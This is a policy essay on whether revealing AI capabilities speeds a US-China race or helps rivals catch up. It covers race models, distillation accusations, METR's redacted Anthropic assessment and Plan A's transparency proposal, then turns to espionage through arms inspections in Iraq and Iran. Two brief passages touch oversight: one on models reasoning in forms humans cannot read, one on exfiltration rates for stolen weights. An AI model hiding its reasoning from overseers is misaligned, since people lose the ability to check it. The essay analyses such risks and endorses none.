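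This supports openness about what developers have built but not yet released. A system card published at launch would reveal it too late. But openness doesn't guarantee restraint, because both firms racing is a possible outcome at every lag in the model. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about profit-seeking companies, but think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

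A rival's conduct may matter as much as its capability. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide their resources between speed and safety in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans at a wide range of mental tasks. With enough competitors, firms keep racing even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because a disaster would hurt them whether or not they took part. According to a summary by the public policy school UChicago Harris (2026), if one firm can convincingly commit to going more slowly and investing more in safety, its competitors should slow down too.

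This result concerns commitments and competition, so it doesn't settle whether states should reveal their capabilities. But the equations in Emery-Xu and colleagues also imply that if one state credibly raises its safety level, the other's best response is to raise its own. A state could therefore reassure a rival by proving that it runs long safety tests, even if publishing its models' performance would be unwise. The rival needs proof because a state that wanted to win would also try to persuade it to slow down, while continuing at full speed itself.

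### What people do when they can see each other

All these models assume competitors calculate well. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave. They recruited participants online and paired them, with each playing a company in a technology race.

In every round, both players chose "safe" or "unsafe" development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. After five rounds, each further round had a 20 per cent chance of ending the game. The player who went furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk grew with the share of unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

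The main analysis covers 338 participants and 2,888 decisions, from the second round onwards. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two main predictions in advance, and the results supported neither. They expected people facing a maximum risk of 90 per cent to play more safely than people facing 60 per cent, but both groups chose unsafe development about 56 per cent of the time. They also expected people's willingness to gamble in a separate task to predict their choices, but it did not. A group added later, which faced a maximum risk of 10 per cent, chose unsafe development more often, at 64 per cent.

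They then looked for other patterns and found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had just done so. In the fullest versions of the main analysis, an opponent's unsafe move nearly doubled the odds that a player would choose unsafe development, if the player had chosen safe development in the previous round and the race position was average. A different analysis allowed some pairs to be more reckless than others from the start. There, the effect was less than half as large and no longer clearly distinguishable from chance, so part of the apparent copying may reflect differences between pairs.

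The finding in the title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is even weaker. When both players had previously chosen safe development, those further behind were more likely to switch to unsafe, but this was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). After a player's own unsafe move, the pattern tended to reverse.

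All players saw their opponent's last choice, total earnings, accumulated risk and progress in the race. The experiment varied the maximum risk but never hid a rival's progress, so it can't show whether people would have played more safely without that information. The setback also hurt only the winner, whereas an AI disaster in the race models hurts everyone.

Still, the copying pattern suggests that seeing a rival's choices may encourage restraint when those choices are safe and recklessness when they are reckless. Researchers could test the effect of openness directly by running the same game with some pairs who can't see each other's progress and others who can see only each other's safety choices.

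### How decisive is a small lead in AI?

To choose between these models, a government would need to know how much a small lead in AI raises a state's chance of winning. In the main illustration by Emery-Xu and colleagues, openness becomes more dangerous than secrecy when *m* passes 6. At that point, a performance lead of 0.2 gives a state a 77 per cent chance of winning. Nobody has measured the equivalent figure for AI, and doing so would be hard because the race has no agreed finishing line.

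Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest, as a rough guide, that a race is probably more decisive when researchers are confident that progress will be fast and know what produces it. In 2023 they warned that excitement about language models might be hype, because experts still placed transformative AI decades away. The mood has changed since then. In September 2026, as Fudenberg and Koh recount, the heads of several leading American AI companies supported slowing development so that safety work could catch up. By this guide, states are now more likely to treat the race as decisive, and so to react badly to news that a rival is close.

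But fast progress alone doesn't make a small lead decisive. At the rates of improvement that Barnett cites, a six-month lead in training methods is equivalent to having 1.7 to 7.7 times as much compute. That is a large advantage, but it may not last if the rival learns the same methods six months later. The lead would matter much more if the leader could use its AI to speed up its own research and widen the lead, or if six months were long enough to gain a lasting military advantage.

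Governments will also act on their beliefs about these things, right or wrong. In a model from the research institute RAND, the decision to accelerate depends on the perceived benefits of being first and the perceived risks. Two states that think a small lead would be decisive may therefore behave as if *m* were high, even if it is low.

Knowing the gap could also help states make a deal. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for being ahead are high, such a pact can prevent a race only for some sizes of gap. The two states would therefore need a fairly good idea of how far apart they are to tell whether a pact was possible. But learning that they were nearly level could itself set off the race.

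## How much does disclosure help a rival catch up?

News that a rival is close may speed up a race, but disclosure can also help a competitor catch up, and how much depends on what it reveals. A laboratory that learns only that a result is possible can justify paying for the search. If it also learns which line of research produced the result, it can skip many dead ends. With a method detailed enough to repeat, it mainly needs good engineers and enough chips. If it gets the finished model, it needs only the chips to run it.

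### Results, directions, methods and models

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model far more capable than its predecessors, without explaining how it had achieved the improvement. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of that improvement, quotes Anthropic as crediting human research for the gains it could identify. Anthropic called its interviews with the researchers the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly", because the details were "research-sensitive". Competitors therefore learned that a large improvement was possible, but not what the new idea was or how much of the improvement came from using more compute.

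OpenAI also revealed a research direction when it released o1, a reasoning model that writes out a long chain of steps before answering, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training adjusts its weights to favour the attempts that score well. It published charts showing that o1 did better with more of this training and with more time to reason before answering. But it withheld the details of the method and the model's raw reasoning.

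On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model, R1, with a paper on the method used to train it. The paper described the learning algorithm and how the company scored the model's attempts at problems, for instance by checking a mathematical answer against the known solution. Within days, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, had used a similar approach to teach a small model to solve a number puzzle, for less than $30 by their own account. This showed that outsiders could make the basic idea work cheaply, though the researchers had not rebuilt R1.

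DeepSeek released R1's weights on the same day, so anyone with enough chips could run it. Armed forces can use such releases too. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes linked to the military, had adapted one of Meta's openly released Llama models for military intelligence work. They did not need to know how Meta had trained it. But weights alone don't show how to build a better model, so over several years a published method may help a rival more than a published model.

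### The 130 days between o1 and R1

DeepSeek's R1 came out 130 days after o1 and scored about as well on several tests of mathematics and coding. DeepSeek had shown a preview after 69 days. There are several problems with treating these figures as the time a capable rival needs once it knows which direction to pursue.

DeepSeek published the reinforcement learning algorithm behind R1 in February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared, so it might have built a reasoning model the following winter even if OpenAI had revealed nothing. OpenAI also alleges that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its models. If so, R1 was partly the result of copying, not only of what OpenAI had announced.

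Release dates also don't measure how far apart two laboratories are. OpenAI had been working on o1 for some time before the public saw it, and in December 2024 it announced a stronger successor, o3. So when DeepSeek matched o1 with R1, OpenAI already had a better model.

OpenAI withheld the method and the raw reasoning, but DeepSeek, a strong competitor, still released a comparable model within five months. We don't know how much longer DeepSeek would have taken if OpenAI had stayed silent, and a government would need to know that to judge how much disclosure helps a rival. This is also a single case from 2024, and the method turned out to be fairly simple. An advance that depends on ten times as many chips would probably spread more slowly, however much its inventors revealed.

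### Distillation

A rival that can only query a model can still acquire some of its abilities through distillation, in which it sends the model many prompts, keeps the good answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The rival doesn't get the original weights or training method, and it needs a reasonably capable model to start with. But it saves much of the work of finding out what a good answer looks like.

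DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with R1, to train smaller models from Alibaba and Meta, which became much better at reasoning. DeepSeek's licence allows other companies to train their own models on R1's outputs, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models.

In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, and in February 2026 it repeated the accusation in a memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives. Later that month Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed about 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

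DeepSeek had answered the earlier accusation in September 2025, when *Nature* published its paper on R1. DeepSeek's researchers told the journal's reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the underlying model had been trained on web pages, some containing text written by other companies' AI. Both statements could be true even if OpenAI found suspicious traffic, because the traffic might have served some other purpose or a different model.

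Anthropic's totals are large compared with the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used, but they don't show how much any of the three companies gained. Many exchanges may have been useless for training, and outsiders can't inspect the account records. The accusers also have a commercial interest in restricting their competitors. Still, officials in Washington are taking the problem seriously, and a 2026 list of recommendations from the think tank IFP urges Congress and several agencies to help companies counter "adversarial distillation".

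When a state tries to reassure a rival by letting the rival's experts query a model, how much it gives away depends heavily on the number of questions they ask. A test with a few thousand questions could give the experts a fair idea of what the model can do, while passing on much less than millions of unrestricted exchanges would.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A company may also let an outside evaluator see its secrets and publish only the conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a test of this arrangement. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, wanted to know how much AI was already speeding up Anthropic's AI development.

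METR's staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and put in roughly the hours of 2.5 full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on staffing and the use of AI. Anthropic also showed METR measurements from training, the compute used in each area of training, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one, among other things, according to a list by METR quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

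Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, and they were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it.

The main publishable evidence was an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. The published evidence therefore suggests an acceleration, but its size is uncertain.

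METR had stronger evidence that it could not publish. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's list of what is missing includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

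The redactions hid the methods but left the result and some of the research direction visible. A Chinese laboratory can now read that Anthropic has roughly doubled its rate of progress, and that AI assistance probably contributed more than extra chips did. It can also learn from an interview Brinsa recounts that researchers used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more ideas. But it can't see which bottlenecks Anthropic has overcome, and knowing that would help it decide where to assign its own staff.

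This was probably news to foreign analysts. IFP notes that independent tests by the research group Epoch AI had shown no recent acceleration as of August 2026. Mowshowitz thinks someone looking only at released models could have argued that Mythos was a single jump in a steady trend, but that the scores of unreleased models ruled this out.

A reader can compare the published trend with independent tests of released models and see how much the estimate changes when METR changes its assumptions. But outsiders can't check the conclusion that Anthropic is moving about twice as fast, because it also depends on the redacted evidence, so they have to trust METR's judgement and independence. METR took no payment, but it disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

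Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities work and safety work. A rival government looking for reassurance would have found this check particularly useful.

Public summaries can also mislead without containing a false statement. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research but had not yet doubled the pace. According to Brinsa, the company gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup in a private version, and called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

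Even an allied parliament could not get the missing evidence. In November Liam Byrne, chair of the British House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full report. Pip White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December but accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that commercial sensitivity was no reason to withhold the report from a committee that would keep it confidential, and asked for a copy by 11 December. Anthropic seems very unlikely to volunteer to Beijing what it will not share privately with a British committee.

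Anthropic prefers to give trusted evaluators deep access. It says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it, such as compute and training information, is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. But evaluators who hold secrets become targets. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and probed its systems in May, in one case trying to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

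The arrangement also limits what evaluators can discover. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, writes in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that the organisation had to justify each question in an earlier study by linking it to a particular risk. It could not just ask a company to describe its training process in detail, and for months only a small group within METR could discuss the answers. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop sound safety standards while relying on judgements that outsiders can't examine.

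### Plan A: publish almost everything

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made the opposite proposal in July 2026 as part of its AI 2040 scenario. Under its Plan A, the United States and China would jointly regulate frontier AI and slow its development. The group compares four ways to handle the research:

- **Total research transparency.** Anyone can see nearly all the code, experiments and algorithms, and can pay to run experiments on the latest models. Model weights and some training data stay secret.
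- **Filtered transparency.** Research takes place inside secure data centres, with American and Chinese auditors present. Researchers can go home, and the auditors can release reports that both governments have approved.
- **Algorithmic security.** Researchers and auditors stay on site and can't communicate with the outside, so the world has to trust the auditors.
- **A ban on AI research that needs large amounts of compute.** States could check this through declarations and inspections, without seeing any algorithms.

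The AI Futures Project guesses that 67 per cent of algorithmic progress would leak under total transparency, 47 per cent under filtered transparency and 14 per cent under algorithmic security. It calls these estimates very rough, says its members are not security experts, and invites security experts to make their own estimates.

The practical meaning of these percentages depends on how fast methods improve. Barnett's range for yearly gains was a factor of 3 to 60. If a leak of 50 per cent means that an outsider gets half of the progress on a multiplying scale (so a threefold gain out of a ninefold one), a secret project would receive the following help from one year of leaks:

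| | Share leaked | If methods improve 3-fold | If methods improve 60-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Total transparency** | 67% | 2.1-fold | 16-fold |
| **Filtered transparency** | 47% | 1.7-fold | 7-fold |
| **Algorithmic security** | 14% | 1.2-fold | 1.8-fold |

The difference between total and filtered transparency ranges from modest to more than a factor of two every year. Plan A would also limit how fast anyone could develop new algorithms, so the actual yearly gains should be smaller. This limit is the group's main protection against leaks because it leaves fewer new methods for a secret project to steal.

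The weights need a different kind of protection. Total transparency would limit all information leaving a research data centre to about one megabyte a second. At that rate, a terabyte of weights, roughly the size of the leading open models, would take about 11.6 days to copy out. A thief who could use only 1 per cent of the connection without being noticed would need more than three years. Compressing the weights to half their size would halve both times.

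A 100-kilobyte description of a training method, by contrast, would get out in a tenth of a second, so the cap might protect weights but not algorithms. The cap also covers only one route out. Developers would still have to send finished models over a much faster connection to the data centres that serve customers, and a thief could try to steal them there instead.

The AI Futures Project accepts the leaks mainly because it fears bad regulation more than secret projects. If only companies and a few officials can see the research, governments will depend on advice from the people they are supposed to regulate. With open research, academics and competing companies could examine the evidence too, and many more people could work on safety. A state planning to break the rules would also find thousands of outsiders harder to fool than a small team of auditors, because it would be harder to predict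 what they might notice in the records.

The group also expects openness to weaken the incentive to race. Suppose a company could make its models more capable by letting them reason in a form humans can't read. Today it might do so for fear that a competitor will do it first. If everyone could see and copy the new method immediately, the company would gain little from it and have less reason to take the risk.

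This argument is persuasive for companies that compete mainly through secret methods, but weaker for states that can compete in other ways, such as by building more data centres, unless the agreement limits those too. The AI Futures Project also expects leading AI companies and much of the American government to oppose the plan. Cotra likes the idea, but writes in Planned Obsolescence that it would essentially wipe out the companies' valuable intellectual property and require the United States to give up much of its lead over China. She expects a more limited system based on outside auditors.

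### Bostrom on openness

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought that sharing AI research would mostly do good in the short and medium term, because more people could use and build on it. He worried that in the long term openness would make a race to very advanced AI closer, leaving the leader less time to stop and test its system.

Bostrom found sharing safety techniques much more attractive than sharing the methods that make systems more capable, because other developers could use the safety techniques to reduce the danger. Companies often make the same distinction, although some safety techniques also make models more useful.

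Plan A and Bostrom's analysis differ mainly in what protects the time needed for safety work. For Bostrom, it is the leader's advantage, which openness erodes. Under Plan A, everyone agrees to go slowly, so nobody needs a lead to be careful. If the agreement holds, the leak does relatively little harm. But if the agreement collapses after a few years, the United States and China will both have the same published algorithms and no limits on using them, and neither can undo the disclosure. A government that starts with filtered transparency can still open up later, once it has seen whether the limits work.

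## Have arms inspections been used for espionage?

Arms inspections have been used for espionage at least once. In the 1990s American intelligence agencies used the United Nations' weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's guards. Iran makes a similar charge against the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, but has published little evidence for it. During the Cold War the Soviet Union rejected several inspection schemes because it expected them to include spies, so nobody found out whether it was right.

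### Open Skies and the test ban

At the Geneva summit in July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the superpowers exchange plans of their military installations and let each other's aircraft photograph them. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev dismissed this "Open Skies" plan as a scheme for espionage. The plan would have helped American target planners, who had poor maps of the Soviet interior. Soviet officials could already learn a great deal about the United States from published maps and newspapers.

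Despite the refusal, American U-2 spy planes began flying over the Soviet Union in July 1956. Eisenhower had approved the plane eight months before the summit. Its photographs showed far fewer long-range bombers than the US Air Force had feared, which helped Eisenhower resist demands to build more American ones. By refusing, Moscow gave up its own chance to photograph the United States from the air, and it could not stop the American flights until it shot down a U-2 in May 1960.

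American officials worried about inspections too. In a 1951 report quoted by Coe and Vaynman, the CIA warned that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but would increase the risk of "sensitive disclosures by the US". The agency tried to work out which side would gain more from collateral information, meaning anything a monitor learns beyond what it was allowed to ask about. The CIA recommended limiting inspections, even though it saw no other way to confirm Soviet compliance.

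In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send teams to suspicious sites. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the Americans asked for seven, as Daley recounts, and they also disagreed about how the inspections should work. That summer Khrushchev withdrew the offer, saying he would not open the country to NATO's spies. The treaty they signed in August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, the ones that needed inspectors. Both countries went on testing underground for more than 25 years.

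### How the inspectors worked in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its longer-range missiles. It created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check that Iraq did so, while the IAEA handled the nuclear part. Iraq accepted the terms under pressure in May 1991. Inspectors could go anywhere without notice, interview staff, copy documents, take samples and install cameras. *The Case of the Spies Without a Country* (Weiner, 1999) reports that more than 7,000 inspectors served over seven years.

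UNSCOM borrowed many of its experts from governments and had no intelligence section of its own. In 1992 it asked UN members for help tracking Iraqi weapons. TIME reported in January 1999 that the United States lent it a U-2 and gave it satellite photographs, and that about 40 other countries contributed, including Russia, which sent a senior KGB officer. Inspectors had to sign a pledge not to tell their own governments what they found. But an inspector on loan from an intelligence service would eventually go back to it, and UNSCOM had no obvious way to enforce the pledge.

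The inspections changed in August 1995, when Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. He described an elaborate system for hiding evidence from the inspectors. The Special Security Organization and the Special Republican Guard ran it, and they also protected Saddam and his palaces. Kamel also told UN inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons in 1991, which turned out to be largely true, but his account of the concealment made a stronger impression on them.

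### The eavesdropping UNSCOM agreed to

From 1996, inspectors carried radio scanners in their backpacks to listen to the units that Kamel had named, hoping to catch them moving weapons or documents. They sent the recordings to Britain, Israel and the United States for analysis, according to *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999). The British worked through thousands of hours of Arabic conversation and found about 99 per cent of it useless.

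In March 1998 American intelligence replaced the backpacks with automated devices. TIME's sources said an operative from the Pentagon's intelligence agency entered Iraq with an UNSCOM team to help install the devices, which were hidden in everyday objects. They sent what they picked up to the National Security Agency in Maryland by satellite. Weiner found that only a handful of Americans, Britons, Australians and New Zealanders had full access to the results, which angered the Russians, French and Chinese.

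Accounts differ on who controlled the new system. Scott Ritter, the former US Marine who had led UNSCOM's work on concealment, said that Washington had taken it over and stopped telling the inspectors what it heard. *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* (Lynch, 1999) quotes UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, calling this "completely false". According to the Arms Control Association's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, American officials said that they gave Butler and his American deputy the intelligence relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. They called the rest a by-product, and blamed Iraq for using the same organisations to guard its weapons and its leader.

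The American government itself acknowledged that it had collected information on Saddam's security forces through the inspections and had kept material unrelated to weapons, so the main point does not depend on Ritter.

### The antennas UNSCOM did not know about

A more serious report appeared in *The Washington Post* on 2 March 1999. In 1996 UNSCOM had installed equipment to send pictures from its cameras at Iraqi sites to its headquarters in Baghdad. The newspaper's sources said that the American technicians who set up the equipment had hidden antennas inside it, which intercepted messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. Springer pointed out in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that this operation had no connection with the search for banned weapons.

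The report relied on unnamed officials. The White House and the State Department refused to discuss it directly, and Butler, his predecessor Rolf Ekeus and UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan denied knowing of such an operation. The account is detailed and plausible, but Washington did not confirm it in 1999, although it had confirmed the scanning.

Ritter also claimed that nine CIA officers were in Iraq with an inspection team during a failed coup in June 1996, and might have organised it. He did not offer proof for all his claims, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, and the White House denied that intelligence gathered for UNSCOM had served any attempt to overthrow Saddam. The CIA was backing Saddam's opponents at the time, but no one has proved that it used the inspectors to do so.

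### From inspections to air strikes

On 16 December 1998, after Butler reported that Iraq was not cooperating, the United States and Britain began four days of bombing, which they called Operation Desert Fox. They said they aimed to weaken Iraq's ability to make and use banned weapons. But the defence analyst William Arkin, writing for *The Washington Post*, counted only 13 sites connected with such weapons or missiles on the list of 100 targets. Another 35 were air defences and three were army bases. The remaining 49 belonged to the regime, including palaces, secret police offices and the barracks of individual guard battalions.

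This was partly because the American commander, General Anthony Zinni, would bomb only sites that analysts had identified with great confidence. The analysts could not locate chemical or biological weapons that precisely, but they knew where Saddam's guards slept. Arkin wrote that UNSCOM's folders for inspecting particular buildings became the basis for the folders that pilots used to bomb them.

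Eleven days earlier, Lynch had reported that it was unclear whether intelligence from the eavesdropping helped to select targets. American officials admitted to TIME that the devices had picked up details of possible targets, but one said that the information "helped us only moderately", because the United States was already watching Iraq in many other ways. So inspections very probably helped the bombers, though nobody outside the American government can say how much.

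The spying did not end the inspections by itself. Iraq had banned inspections in August 1998 and the remaining monitoring in October, months before newspapers reported the spying, and the inspectors left just before the bombing. But the reports made it much harder to send them back. Russia called for UNSCOM to be abolished, and in December 1999 the Security Council replaced it with UNMOVIC, which did not get inspectors into Iraq until November 2002. A UN panel had recommended using UN employees as inspectors wherever possible and making the next round of monitoring, "if anything, more intrusive" than the last.

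### Why Saddam guarded the palaces

Iraqi officials allowed many inspections and obstructed others. Almost all the obstruction involved palaces and the Special Security Organization. Coe and Vaynman argue that this pattern shows what Saddam feared most. They rely on a 2018 study by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, who used Iraqi documents and recordings that American forces captured after the 2003 invasion.

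Inspectors had good reasons to want access to the palaces and the security organisation, because the palace grounds were large enough to hide a weapons programme and the organisation had hidden evidence before. But anyone who toured the palaces would learn how the guards protected Saddam, and could learn even more by questioning the guards. On the recordings, Saddam and his senior officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. He had survived uprisings, coup plots and assassination attempts, some with American support. In Operation Desert Fox, the United States then bombed the places he had tried to close to inspectors.

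Senior officials in Washington took the refusals as evidence that Saddam Hussein had weapons to hide. Some analysts suggested that he might also be worried about his own safety, but they had little influence. American intelligence agencies concluded in 1997, 1999 and 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons, based mostly on its past behaviour. Iraq had fooled them before the Gulf War, so they did not take a lack of direct evidence, even from inspections, as a sign that it had disarmed.

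After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country and found no such weapons. It concluded that Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but intended to restart them once the UN lifted sanctions.

### Was he bluffing to deter Iran?

An older explanation is that Saddam wanted Iran to think he still had chemical or biological weapons. *Beware of Dog*, an article in the *Yale Review of International Studies*, draws on the FBI's 2004 interrogations of him to argue that he was bluffing to deter Iran and other enemies. The motive is believable because Iraq had fought Iran for eight years and its army was much weaker after 1991.

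But Iraq kept telling the world that it had disarmed, which makes a bluff less likely. Someone who wanted to create doubt would also have had more reason to block inspectors at factories and laboratories than at the leader's private quarters. Saddam partly supported the other explanation, fear of exposure, when he told the FBI he had feared that inspectors would show Iran where Iraq was weak and where an attack would do the most damage. He could have had that fear even if he also wanted Iran to believe he had weapons.

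Koblentz's explanation fits the late 1990s better than the years before 1995, when Iraq obstructed inspectors because it really was hiding things, including most of its biological weapons programme. The captured records are incomplete. The same organisation guarded Saddam and concealed the weapons programmes, so the location of a blocked inspection does not by itself show which secret Iraq was protecting. Saddam may have had both motives. The Foreign Service Journal (2010) adds that he thought the Americans must already know the state of his programmes, in which case he would have seen little benefit in proving it to them.

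Coe and Vaynman probably go too far in thinking that, if inspections had carried no risk, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse them and there would have been no war. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright suggested in 1997 that sanctions would stay while Saddam remained in power, even if he disarmed, so he could expect little reward for cooperating. Iraq admitted inspectors to its palaces after UNMOVIC arrived in late 2002, and the United States still invaded, although the inspectors had found no banned weapons programmes.

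### Iran's accusations against the IAEA

Iran has accused the IAEA of passing secrets to Israel. In June 2025 an Iranian news agency cited an intelligence source who said that captured Israeli files proved the accusation. According to TASS's *IAEA cooperated with Israel against Iran*, the source alleged that the IAEA had handed over confidential Iranian letters and the names of nuclear scientists who were later assassinated.

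The documents that Iranian media then published did not prove this. Shafaq News' *IAEA director-Israel collaboration* reports that they concerned meetings between Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, and an Israeli diplomat, including a request for one in May 2016. Grossi was then Argentina's ambassador in Vienna, where diplomats who deal with the agency meet constantly. Israel Hayom's *Iranian media claims first leak from documents allegedly stolen from Israel* (2025) found no concrete evidence in the first batch, and The Jerusalem Post noted that some of it was already public. Both newspapers are Israeli and unsympathetic to Tehran, but Iran has had every reason to publish stronger evidence if it has any.

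The wider claims fall into three groups:

- **Sabotage.** Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant around 2010, required detailed knowledge of the equipment. Journalists reported in 2019 that Dutch intelligence had recruited an engineer who got inside the plant, so the attackers apparently had a source of their own.
- **Killings.** A UN sanctions resolution in 2007 publicly named Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the scientist whom assassins killed in 2020, and mentioned that the IAEA wanted to interview him. Inspections had therefore drawn attention to him, but openly, and the killers still needed to know where he would be.
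- **The strikes of June 2025.** An Iranian opposition group had revealed the Natanz plant in 2002, and Western governments announced the one at Fordow in 2009. The IAEA's regular reports gave details of the equipment and uranium at both. Israel belongs to the agency and receives those reports, so it did not need a spy to read them.

Inspections made Iran's programme better known to everyone, which may well have helped Israel and the United States plan attacks. There is no good public evidence that inspectors secretly passed on targets or names.

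Grossi has called it absurd to think that an IAEA report caused the war. He has also accused Iran of spying on the agency. Days before the strikes, he said the IAEA had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analysed the agency's confidential documents some years earlier, according to Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* (2025).

### Access since the 2025 strikes

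Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, the day after the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, and the United States joined later that month. In July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Iran cited security concerns and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026). An adviser to the speaker of parliament accused inspectors of spying and said the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, could no longer enter the country.

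Some inspectors returned that autumn, and by November they had visited many of the sites that the attackers had not bombed. A second war began on 28 February 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran* reported that in June Grossi said a new memorandum between Washington and Tehran required inspections, but that Iran insisted on keeping key sites closed until it had a final deal. In August the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation said that inspectors could not visit damaged sites until there were agreed rules for wartime inspections, according to PressTV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026).

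By November 2026 the agency had still not seen the bombed plants, and in the previous quarter it had inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power station, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026). It also could not account for Iran's highly enriched uranium. When the first war began, Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. Iran has declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, but in September the agency did not know its exact location, according to the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026).

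The United States and its European allies say that no technical or safety reason prevents inspections, and that Iran cannot suspend a legal obligation. Iran replies that they are blaming the victim. Iran has reason to fear inspections even if the inspectors are honest, because an accurate report on which tunnels had collapsed and where the uranium lay would show the United States and Israel what their bombs had missed. But a government that wanted to build a weapon in secret would also have reason to refuse, and outsiders cannot tell which motive explains Iran's refusal.

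### Soviet visitors and the Farewell documents

During the détente of the 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cooperate in science, space, farming and other civilian fields. Soviet delegations toured American companies and laboratories. These were goodwill visits rather than treaty inspections, but they raised the same problem that visitors might be gathering intelligence for their government.

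The Soviet Union put intelligence officers in its visiting delegations, according to an article in a CIA journal by Gus Weiss, a former White House official. On a tour of Boeing, one guest had put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples from the factory floor. Weiss had worked on material from Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer whom the French code-named Farewell. In 1981 and 1982 Vetrov gave French intelligence about 4,000 documents on the Soviet effort to acquire Western technology, and France shared them with Washington. The documents identified more than 200 officers working abroad for the KGB's technology branch, and listed what the branch had obtained and what it still wanted.

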